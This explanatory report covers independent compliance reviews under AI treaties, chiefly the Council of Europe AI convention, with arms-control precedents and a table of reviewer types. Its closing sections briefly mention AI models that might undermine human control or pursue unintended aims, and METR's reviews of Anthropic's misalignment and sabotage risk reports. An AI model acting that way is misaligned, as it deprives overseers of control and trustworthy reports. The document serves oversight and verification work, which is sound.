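# Independent expert reviews of compliance with an AI treaty, and the consent they require

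## What is a third-party compliance review, and does any AI treaty provide for one?

In a third-party compliance review, outside experts or organisations that act for none of a treaty's members examine whether a state is meeting its obligations under the treaty. Governments have accepted such reviews in several fields, including human rights, but for artificial intelligence (AI) they are still a proposal. The only binding international treaty on AI that states have adopted, a Council of Europe convention of 2024, does not provide for such reviews. Its members could add a review procedure later if they agreed on one.

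### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty is a written agreement under international law, usually between states, though bodies such as the European Union (EU) can join some treaties. To join, a government normally signs the treaty and then ratifies it. Signing shows that it intends to join but usually does not yet oblige it to carry out the treaty. When it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament, it formally accepts the obligations. Many treaties enter into force only after a minimum number of ratifications. From then on, each state or organisation that has ratified is a party, legally bound to do what the treaty requires.

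The duty to comply with an AI treaty falls on governments. Companies that train AI models are not parties and have no obligations under the treaty, so governments have to bind them through domestic laws and regulators. Reviewers would therefore spend much of their time examining those laws and regulators, and how firmly officials apply the laws.

Parties usually set up permanent bodies to run a treaty. The Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all the parties, is generally the highest decision-making body. It adopts rules of procedure, discusses problems and makes recommendations. A secretariat, a standing staff of international officials, prepares the meetings, collects documents from the parties and keeps the records.

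Compliance means that a party's conduct matches its obligations, while implementation means passing laws and creating offices to carry out a treaty. Under the Council of Europe convention, for example, parties must require, where appropriate, that AI systems be tested before their first use. A party that passes a testing law has implemented this duty. It may still be failing to comply if its regulator never asks for test results, and reading the law would not reveal this.

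### Four ways to check compliance

The cheapest check is the self-report, a party's own account of how it carries out the treaty. The party's officials write it. They can see everything the government holds, and they choose what to include. Where the treaty makes reporting a duty, a party cannot lawfully refuse, though it can report late or say very little. The Council of Europe convention relies on self-reports and requires each party to submit one to the Conference within two years of joining.

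In a peer review, officials from other parties examine a country's compliance. They normally start from the self-report, put questions to the government and sometimes visit the country. Under the United Nations Convention against Corruption, for example, two other parties review each party and visit only if it agrees. Peer reviewers know how governments work, but they answer to their own governments, which have diplomatic interests and will face the same review.

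Third-party reviewers do not represent a government. They may be experts who serve in a personal capacity, or an organisation that the treaty's bodies hire. Besides the state's self-report, they can use court decisions, academic work, evidence from civil society groups and their own interviews. One such group, GREVIO, covers violence against women and published its first full evaluation of Ukraine on 4 September 2026 (Council of Europe, *Ukraine*, 2026). Whether a state can refuse reviewers depends on the treaty. Some treaties rely on advance consent, which a state gives once, by joining. Others allow case-by-case consent, so a state can accept or decline each review, or a single step such as a country visit.

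An inspection is narrower than a compliance review. Inspectors visit a site under treaty powers to check specific facts, such as whether a chemical plant holds what its government declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They get physical access that reviewers rarely have, and a party that accepted inspections by joining the treaty breaks it if it refuses inspectors entry. A review is better suited to judging whether a country's regulator supervises AI companies properly, because that requires weighing many documents and interviews.

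Audits of AI systems are a separate matter, although people often call them third-party reviews too. In the explanatory report to its convention, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of an AI system. Such an auditor examines a product and reports on its maker. The findings could serve as evidence in a review of the state where the company works, but they do not settle whether that state has kept its obligations.

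### The Council of Europe convention and what it covers

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. On 17 May 2024 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, had joined the negotiations. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius that September. It requires parties to ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

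Many obligations in the Council of Europe's AI convention begin with the words "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". Article 8, for example, calls for measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that fit the context and the risk. A party need not pass a new statute. According to the convention's explanatory report, existing laws, administrative guidance and circulars can all count as measures. Article 16 leaves each party to judge which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights and whether to ban them. The text has few fixed thresholds against which a reviewer could judge a government's compliance, so the parties would first need to agree on more exact standards.

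Article 3 defines the convention's scope, which would also set the limits of any review. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party announces its choice in a declaration, which it may amend at any time.

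Norway, the EU and Ukraine have declared different approaches to private actors, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. Ukraine has opted for other appropriate measures but has not specified them. A reviewer could check the EU's conduct against a detailed statute, but would first have to ask Ukraine's government what its measures are.

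A party also "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Frontier developers, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models, train and test a model before anyone outside can use it, so reviewers working under this convention would have little ground for asking about a model at that stage.

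*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which reconstructs the talks partly from interviews, traces the exemptions to bargaining. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility over private companies. The European Commission demanded the exemption for national security. Civil society groups wanted stricter obligations and independent oversight. They could comment on drafts, but the state negotiators kept them out of the final drafting group.

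A party that did nothing about private companies would breach Article 3, so Hoxtell goes too far in writing, at one point, that the treaty excludes private-sector applications. But parties are so free to choose their means that only a very passive government would be easy to fault.

### Who watches the parties

Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a party, "and then periodically thereafter", on what it has done about public authorities and private actors. The Conference decides the format and process. No article requires anyone to examine the reports, question the governments that wrote them or publish an assessment.

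Article 26 adds a check inside each country. A party must have one or more "effective mechanisms to oversee compliance with the obligations in this Convention", and these must work "independently and impartially" with adequate powers, expertise and resources. A data protection authority or a national human rights institution could serve as one. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says the mechanisms should be sufficiently separate from the executive and the legislature, but it also accepts oversight functions within government bodies. Their work is not third-party review because they are organs of the party and the party chooses them, although they may be quite independent of the ministers they supervise. An outside reviewer would probably go to them first for evidence.

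The Conference consists of representatives of the parties. Article 23 allows it to identify problems, make "specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application of this Convention" and hold public hearings. Its recommendations are not binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. The convention sets no fixed interval between meetings. If two parties disagree about what the text requires, Article 29 calls for them to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. The convention gives neither the right to take the other to court.

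The convention mentions outside experts once, in Article 23(6), which allows the Conference to suggest to the Committee of Ministers "appropriate ways to engage relevant expertise" to help put the convention into effect. The Conference therefore cannot hire reviewers under this paragraph on its own authority. It has to ask the Committee, which consists of the Council of Europe's member governments. A party such as Canada or Japan would have no vote there, and the EU has no seat, though its 27 member states do. The experts may also only be meant to advise the parties on implementation, with no mandate to judge them.

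### How the parties could add a review

The Conference is therefore responsible for the compliance procedure. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. The Council of Europe defines consensus as a decision "in the absence of sustained objection and without a formal vote". The explanatory report also says that the rules must ensure effective follow-up, which supporters of a review can cite. But one party that keeps objecting can hold up any rule, including one that would send experts to review its own conduct.

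An amendment to the convention would be harder still, because every party must accept it before it takes effect. The remaining option is a protocol, a separate agreement attached to the treaty. The preamble mentions the possibility of such supplementary agreements, and states that want a review could agree to a protocol without waiting for the rest.

Hoxtell has made the most specific recommendations so far on what the Conference should do, in GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief that ENSURED first published in December 2025 (GPPi is the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin). The brief is addressed to the EU. It finds that the convention lacks a clearly defined compliance mechanism, such as a process for independent monitoring, and warns that a gap could open between what states promise and what they do. At a minimum, in Hoxtell's view, the EU should press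 for these features:

- regular channels through which civil society can take part;
- publication of the parties' compliance reports and of the Conference's assessments;
- a review process to evaluate how each country implements the convention.

Over time the Conference could also receive the power to adopt protocols or guidance on interpretation.

The GPPi brief does not specify who should carry out the review, so a peer review by other governments or a review by outside experts would satisfy its recommendation. Publication may matter as much as the choice of reviewer, because once a self-report is public, journalists, researchers and advocacy groups do not need the government's consent to compare it with what they know.

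Hoxtell argues that demanding standards for reporting and scrutiny could improve compliance but could also deter states that have not yet joined. The states that ratify early will decide how to balance these effects, because they write the first rules and later parties join under them. The brief therefore urged the EU to be among the first to ratify.

### The position in December 2026

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the monthly list that its Treaty Office keeps. Overheid.nl showed 21 signatories and no other ratifications as of 23 October 2026. The most recent signatory was Albania, in June. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gives the same number of signatures and calls the EU the convention's first party, although the convention does not bind even the EU until it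 enters into force.

To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications under Article 30, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the next month. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the Dutch entry of 23 October, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

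According to official records, the United Kingdom and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France is not listed as a separate signatory. Some websites state, contrary to these records, that the treaty entered into force in 2025 after all three countries ratified it.

The Conference of the Parties has therefore never met, and it has no rules of procedure. No party has to submit a report yet. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, which is made up of government representatives, began work on 1 January 2026. The Council of Europe's *New Committee Established* describes it as the convention's custodian until the Conference exists.

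In late 2025 Hoxtell thought the convention would likely reach five ratifications, and it still may. The larger difficulty is that a review procedure under this convention, however well the Conference designed it, would for now not cover the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI developers. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

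On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It showed some political interest in outside checks but did not create any. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is a declaration, so it has no parties in the legal sense. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves room to decide against a test.

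Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A year is a short time for a treaty. The committee that drafted the Council of Europe convention first met in April 2022 and needed about two years to finish the text, even though it had no review clause and the talks did not include China, India or Russia.

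## Who would the reviewers be, and how would a treaty body commission them?

Governments writing a review clause would find little to copy in the AI treaties researchers have drafted so far. The Council of Europe's expert groups on human trafficking and on violence against women are better models, because their treaties specify who the reviewers are, when a review starts and what happens to the result.

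### Commissioning clauses in the AI treaty drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) comes closest to such a clause. The draft treaty would limit the computing power, or compute, used to develop an AI system, banning systems above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and regulating those above 10²¹. In Article V, each party accepts that a protocol is needed to let "independent evaluators" investigate on its territory, and promises to negotiate one in good faith. Parties would therefore have to negotiate access for reviewers, but not yet grant it. Miotti does not specify who would appoint the evaluators, or whether they would examine governments or only companies. Article VI also leaves the creation of a verification agency to later talks. Until then, the parties would rely on self-reports of where large stocks of advanced chips are,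 and on a yearly conference in Geneva.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives outside auditors a larger role. The plan, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, includes a safety protocol that would set up an international agency. The agency would accredit organisations to license and audit AI developers and the companies that sell them compute. It would monitor the treaty's parties itself, and the plan does not provide for it to commission outside experts for this. However, parties would have to cooperate fully with verification, and a later commissioning clause could build on that duty.

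The third well-known draft is Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe it in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, their survey of treaty proposals. It would create an international commission and a joint laboratory, and only the laboratory could develop models above 10²³ operations. Their account mentions no clause on commissioning outside reviewers.

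Other proposals also leave the work to officials. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for an international commission to monitor compliance, and *Article XIII* of a draft agreement against superintelligence has the agency's own staff evaluate AI models. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* comes from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It proposes an international body where national AI safety authorities would work together to audit safety rules across jurisdictions. These audits would be a real check on governments, but they would be peer reviews, because the auditors would be officials of other states.

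### GREVIO and GRETA as working models

GREVIO works under the Council of Europe's *Convention on preventing and combating violence against women and domestic violence*, which opened for signature in Istanbul in 2011. It has 10 to 15 members. Governments elect them through the Committee of the Parties for a four-year term, and members can serve a second term, according to europewatchdog.info's *Combating Violence against Women*.

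Under Article 66 of the Council of Europe treaty, GREVIO's members sit in their individual capacity and must be independent and impartial. The Committee of Ministers set the election procedure but needed the parties' unanimous consent, so each party could veto the rules before anyone knew who would be elected. GREVIO writes its own rules of procedure, and its members have legal immunities on country visits, which make it harder for a host government to pressure them.

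GREVIO reviews the parties in rounds, so no state has to accuse another for a review to begin. At the start of each round, it chooses the treaty provisions to examine and sends the parties a questionnaire. It compares their answers with evidence from civil society groups, national human rights institutions and other international bodies, including complaints people have made to those bodies. If this information is not enough, Article 68 allows a country visit, which GREVIO organises with the national authorities and help from independent national experts.

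GRETA, the group on human trafficking, follows almost the same design under a 2005 convention. It too has 10 to 15 members with four-year terms, evaluates the parties in rounds and arranges its visits with the national authorities. Governments at the Council of Europe have therefore accepted this kind of review twice, but they chose differently for AI. While the AI convention was still a draft, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) was counting on the reporting duty, peer pressure and the future Conference to bring progress over time.

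The design would need some changes for AI. Much of GREVIO's evidence comes from people who have dealt with the police, courts and shelters and are free to talk about it. Companies and security agencies hold much of the evidence on frontier AI, so reviewers would need rules on confidential material, and some of them would have to be able to read a technical test report.

### From trigger to final report

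For GREVIO, the treaty and the group's own rules set most of the procedure in advance. A treaty body that hired reviewers case by case would have to set the procedure separately, starting with what triggers a review. It could review every party in turn, or begin a review at another party's request or after an event such as a serious AI incident or an overdue self-report. Under the Aarhus Convention on environmental rights, members of the public can also bring a case.

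Requests from other parties are the least reliable trigger for a review. In a challenge inspection, one state demands an inspection of another that it suspects of cheating. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have historically not demanded these inspections when the suspect had a great power as its patron. They want unusual computing activity to trigger AI inspections automatically. Without an agreed trigger, every review would start as an accusation, and states with powerful friends would probably escape review.

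The treaty should also name the organ that takes the decision and the majority it needs. A full Conference carries the most authority but may meet only once a year, so a smaller committee could act sooner. Under a consensus rule, the party concerned could stop its own review. According to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026), negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty stalled in 1996 because one state could block the text indefinitely, and Australia broke the deadlock by taking the text to the UN General Assembly. A treaty body is unlikely to have a second forum to turn to each time a party blocks a review. Drafters could instead exclude the reviewed party from the vote, or let a review go ahead unless a majority votes to stop it.

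Once the treaty body has decided, it writes the reviewers' terms of reference. These list the treaty articles and period under review, the sources the reviewers may use, the rules on secrets and the deadline. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, the treaty body might ask the reviewers whether a party's oversight body has the powers and resources that Article 26 requires. If it asked only for an assessment of the country's AI policy, the government could dismiss an unwelcome finding as outside the treaty, and the reviewers might stray into national defence, which the convention does not cover. Asking every party the same questions, as GREVIO does in each round, makes it harder to be strict with one country and lenient with another.

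The mandate determines what skills the reviewers need. A lawyer or former regulator can judge whether an oversight body has enough legal power, but judging whether its staff understand the test results that companies send them requires someone who has run such tests. The secretariat could keep a list of qualified people or invite organisations to bid, and the treaty body would then appoint the reviewers. Other parties would have reason to doubt a favourable report if the reviewed government chose the reviewers, and that government would reject a critical report from reviewers chosen by a rival government.

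Candidates should declare their shareholdings, recent employers, research grants and job offers before they start. These declarations matter in AI because a few companies employ many of the leading specialists. A treaty body could also bar reviewers from working for a developer in the reviewed country for a year or two afterwards, although a long ban would put good candidates off. If nobody checked for conflicts of interest, the discovery that one reviewer owned shares in an AI company could discredit the whole report.

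Reviews also need secure funding, ideally from the treaty's regular budget. *Article III* of the draft agreement against superintelligence, for instance, would finance its agency through assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments on a scale derived from the UN's. If reviews depended on gifts, donors could decide which countries to examine. A government that paid for its own review could pressure the reviewers by paying late.

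Technical specialists would be the most expensive reviewers to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. Even at the bottom of that range, two engineers would cost $250,000 for a three-month review, while two of the best-paid inspectors would cost $65,000. A treaty body could probably afford a few such engineers for short assignments, but would struggle to keep them on its permanent staff.

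The party under review should have the right to comment on the draft report. GREVIO must send its draft to the government and take the comments into account, but it decides on the final text. Officials may know of a new law or court ruling that the reviewers missed, and they can point out passages that would reveal a secret. Correcting avoidable mistakes at this stage also keeps them from drawing attention away from the rest of the findings. The treaty needs a deadline for comments, because otherwise a government could hold up the report by not replying.

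Finally, if the reviewers delivered their report only to the government concerned, the other parties might never see it. GREVIO sends its reports to the party and to the Committee of the Parties. It also publishes them, with any comments from the government, as soon as it adopts them, so no further vote can keep them secret. If a report discusses the security of AI models, the reviewers could publish the main text and put the sensitive details in a confidential annex.

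### Six kinds of reviewer

No candidate is strong on independence, skill, clearance to see secrets and acceptability to rival powers all at once.

| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Clearance to see secrets | Acceptability to rival powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | High if they have no industry ties | Can match the case | Rare outside their own country | Depends on the mix of nationalities |
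| Standing expert committee | High, though governments elect it | Strong on law, needs technical help | Needs special treaty rules | Good if all parties vote |
| National AI institutes | Low, as part of a government | High on AI models | Good at home, poor abroad | Low |
| Private evaluators | Depends on who pays them | High on AI models, lower on law | Limited | Low where most come from one side |
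| Existing international organisation | High | Long experience of verification, little of AI | Has confidentiality rules | Good if the rivals are members |
| Neutral state | High towards industry, lower towards allies | Depends on the state | Good at home, poor abroad | Depends on its alliances |

A treaty body would probably need to combine several kinds of reviewer. An elected committee could hold the mandate, hire technical specialists for particular questions, and sign the report. Some facts may be so sensitive that only people with a security clearance from the reviewed country could check them. The committee would then have to state openly which findings depend on what those people reported.

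A panel of individual experts is quick to assemble, but each new panel has to work out how to interpret the treaty. A standing committee can develop a consistent practice, but members who seek re-election can come under pressure from governments. A GREVIO member who wants a second term, for example, needs the votes of governments that the group reviews. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that pressure, but the committee would lose experienced people on a fixed date. The OPCW already has this problem with its inspectors, who may stay for only seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the limit causes a brain drain.

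### Public and private auditors

Scholefield and colleagues examine who should audit AI companies. Treaty bodies looking for reviewers of states would approach many of the same organisations. The private ones include Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, VirtueAI and METR, which published a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. Researchers recommend an accreditation system for such firms, based on how they run themselves and whether they follow agreed standards.

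Scholefield and colleagues, drawing on work by Merlin Stein and others, divide the tasks by risk and secrecy. Private auditors suit frequent, low-risk tests with "black-box" access, using a model as any customer would. Public auditors with security clearances should run tests for critical risks, which can require "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Private firms could audit a company's security and management under public oversight, because such audits are already common in other high-risk industries and expose fewer secrets.

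The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose follows this division. National AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test models above a compute threshold, and accredited private firms could audit security and management. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The proposal includes no separate review of whether the state did so, though Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

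A compliance review of a government is more like a management audit than a test of an AI model. The reviewers read rules and case files, interview officials and assess whether the regulator has enough staff, so accredited private organisations could do much of this work under a treaty body's supervision. Their independence would still need checking, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for contracts or access to models has a reason to go easy on a regulator the developer prefers.

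National institutes have more of the necessary clearances, but mainly in their own countries. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes will need to recognise each other's results. The British and American institutes have jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which shows that close allies can share such work. Rivals would find this harder. According to Scholefield and colleagues, China had no official national institute in early 2025, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

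In a compliance review, a national institute also has a conflict of interest that better testing methods cannot remove. It belongs to the state under review, and the reviewers may have to judge its own work. Its test results can serve as evidence, but it should not be one of the reviewers.

### What arms control treaties suggest

States have faced the question of who should check on whom many times in arms control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish three models:

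- **Party-on-party:** states inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.
- **Agreement-established:** the treaty creates an organisation with its own inspectors, such as the OPCW.
- **Delegated:** the parties use the inspectors of an organisation that already exists.

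In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties with more parties, an institution supplied them in 47.4%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for the difference: hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. They conclude that institutional inspectors for a multilateral AI treaty have strong historical precedent.

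These percentages are based on small numbers. If the count includes all 99 mechanisms, 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones used institutional inspectors, so slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did without them. The mechanisms are also not independent, because each treaty has three on average. The comparison does not measure which inspection model caught more violations.

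The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the centre's data. Two days is enough time to find a pattern but not to test other explanations for it. The data also concern site inspections, not reviews of a country's laws and regulators. The delegated model is closest to commissioning an outside organisation, but the published results give no separate figure for it. The results support a neutral institution over mutual inspection in a large treaty, but they don't show whether that institution should use its own staff or hire outsiders.

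Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation, modelled largely on the OPCW, instead of having the IAEA take on AI. It would monitor computing activity continuously, with on-site inspections as a second layer. The IAEA is still an attractive candidate because it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the agency's methods relates to AI.

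But nuclear inspectors mostly look for known materials, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They would also have to keep revising their methods, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. These differences matter less for a review of laws and regulators. The IAEA already does similar work when it assesses safety culture at nuclear facilities. Scholefield and colleagues describe how its teams read procedures and interview staff about their attitudes to risk.

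### Australia as a neutral state

A state without frontier developers could also provide reviewers. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, makes this case for Australia. A country with frontier developers might treat them leniently, or use an inspection to spy on its rivals' methods. Australia has no frontier developer to favour and no frontier programme that could use what its inspectors learned.

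Australia also has relevant experience. It hosts 21 stations of the global network that detects nuclear tests, the third most of any country, and has a government office that handles its nuclear and chemical treaty obligations. Its new AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, but only an advisory role and no explicit mandate for verification. Under an agreement with the Australian government, Anthropic has committed to joint safety evaluations with the institute. These could give the institute's staff useful skills, but staff would need to declare the tie before any review involving Anthropic.

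Acceptability is the proposal's weakest point, because Australia is a military ally of the United States. The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally, so it presents the country as a credible contributor to a multilateral verification body. The institute mainly has technical verification in mind, such as checking that nobody has exceeded a limit on training compute. For a review of Chinese or American regulators, Australian experts would be easier to accept on a mixed panel that included experts from countries closer to China.

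## What could reviewers find out about AI development in a country?

Reviewers who could read a country's AI law and its regulator's files could judge fairly well whether the government does what it promised. To learn how the country's AI companies behave, they would also need access to the companies' records and staff. Physical facts, such as what a data centre's chips were computing last month, are the hardest to establish. Engineers have yet to build many of the tools that would let outsiders check such facts without seeing secrets.

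### The law and the regulator

If a treaty required each party to make developers test powerful AI models before release, reviewers would start with the statute, the rules under it and the regulator's budget, which many governments publish. These would show whether the regulator may demand test results, fine a company or stop a release. Reviewers could also find out which office, if any, is clearly in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight Chinese bodies with an interest in the subject, including the army, and finds that Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risk. Reviewers could reach a finding like this without visiting any companies.

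Case files show whether the regulator uses its powers. Reviewers would ask which models developers had notified, what test results they sent, how the regulator replied and whether it ever imposed a penalty. They could then follow a sample of models from notification to decision and interview the officials who handled them. Without the files, they could report only that the law grants these powers and that the government had not shown that the regulator uses them. That finding may embarrass a government, but it does not establish a breach of the treaty.

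Much of the material in those files will come from the companies. In a paper on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) notes that laws or initiatives in the EU, the United States and China provide for oversight bodies to audit AI developers. Developers there also have to report on what their own systems can do, but the United Nations adds that this self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Reviewers should therefore ask what the regulator does with a developer's report, since a regulator that repeats some of the tests knows much more than one that only files the results.

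### How a company behaves

A company may ignore a sound law without the regulator noticing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could examine a company directly. It covers voluntary reviews of whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, the document where the developer explains how it will keep the risks of its models acceptable. By May 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission compliance reviews.

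A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good. Homewood and colleagues call the second kind of check an adequacy review and leave it aside. The difference would matter under a treaty too, because a company can fully comply with a weak national rule. Reviewers would then have to report that the company complied, and raise the rule's weakness with the government.

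The paper poses six design questions and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each. The table shows the minimalist and comprehensive answers.

| Design question | Minimalist answer | Comprehensive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with domain experts |
| Which sources do they use? | Plans and organisation charts | Plans, internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
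| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a detailed list of controls drawn from it |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | A public summary, with details for key stakeholders |
| What if the company falls short? | No delay to its work | Certain actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| When do reviews happen? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months |

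What reviewers can find probably depends most on which sources they use. Suppose a company has promised to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An organisation chart shows that a team is responsible for this, and internal reports show that the team has a test plan. Interviews can reveal whether the team ran the test before release and what managers did about a bad result. Reviewers need technical records to confirm that the results are for the model the company released. If they saw only the chart, they could find no fault with a company that never ran the test.

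Vague promises also make compliance hard to judge. If a framework says that the company will apply "appropriate" security, two honest reviewers can disagree about whether it did. Their verdict is easier to defend if they check a list of controls, each of which is either in place or missing. Homewood and colleagues also consider scoring each process by its maturity, which suits duties that a company can carry out more or less well. A state's reviewers could use either method, and they would especially need one under a treaty as loosely worded as the Council of Europe's AI convention.

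Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve conduct as well as measure it. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff may tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. The main danger is a leak. They cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. Companies can log every file a reviewer opens, give each reviewer access to only part of the material and keep documents in a reading room. A foreign reviewer would probably face all of these precautions, since the theft of a leading model's weights could damage national security as well as the company.

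### From customer access to a model's internals

Records describe what a model did in other people's tests. To run their own tests, reviewers need access to the model, and companies can grant different levels of access.

Anyone can use a released model as an ordinary customer, so a reluctant government could do little to stop reviewers from testing it that way. If the model gives dangerous instructions, the reviewers have a clear finding. But if it refuses, they cannot tell whether the model could not produce the instructions or a safeguard blocked them. They also learn nothing about models that a company uses only in-house, which may be its most capable.

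The company can go further and switch the safeguards off, which is standard practice in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Reviewers can then measure what the model could do if somebody stole it or got past its safeguards. A company may also let them retrain the model on a small set of examples, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers.

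Transcripts of the model's past work show how it behaved when nobody had set up a test for the reviewers, but there are an enormous number of them. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million for one search of its records.

With white-box access, reviewers can study a model's weights and its internal activity while it works. They can look for signs of anything its answers conceal, and confirm that the model they tested is the one the company runs. This access carries the greatest risk of theft, so a company would probably allow it only on its own premises and machines.

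Reviewers could often assess a state's compliance without access to the AI models themselves. If the treaty says that a regulator must test models, reviewers can establish most of what they need from the regulator's test records and from interviews with the testers. They would need access to a model if they doubted the results, or if the treaty limited the capabilities a model may have.

Even with complete access, reviewers may not be able to determine whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A treaty that merely required models to be "safe" would leave reviewers with a scientific dispute, but they could check compliance with a requirement to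 run named tests and report the results.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest existing practice to a third-party review of a state is the review of AI companies' risk reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In these reports, a company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both a redacted and an unredacted draft. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

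In October 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as a blog post on the report notes (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether "low" was right for the models of July 2026.

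The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could therefore judge the company's argument, but had little way to find out what it had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any passage, but it redacted nothing. METR reports that after Anthropic's comments it changed some wording and improved a point of method, but altered none of its conclusions.

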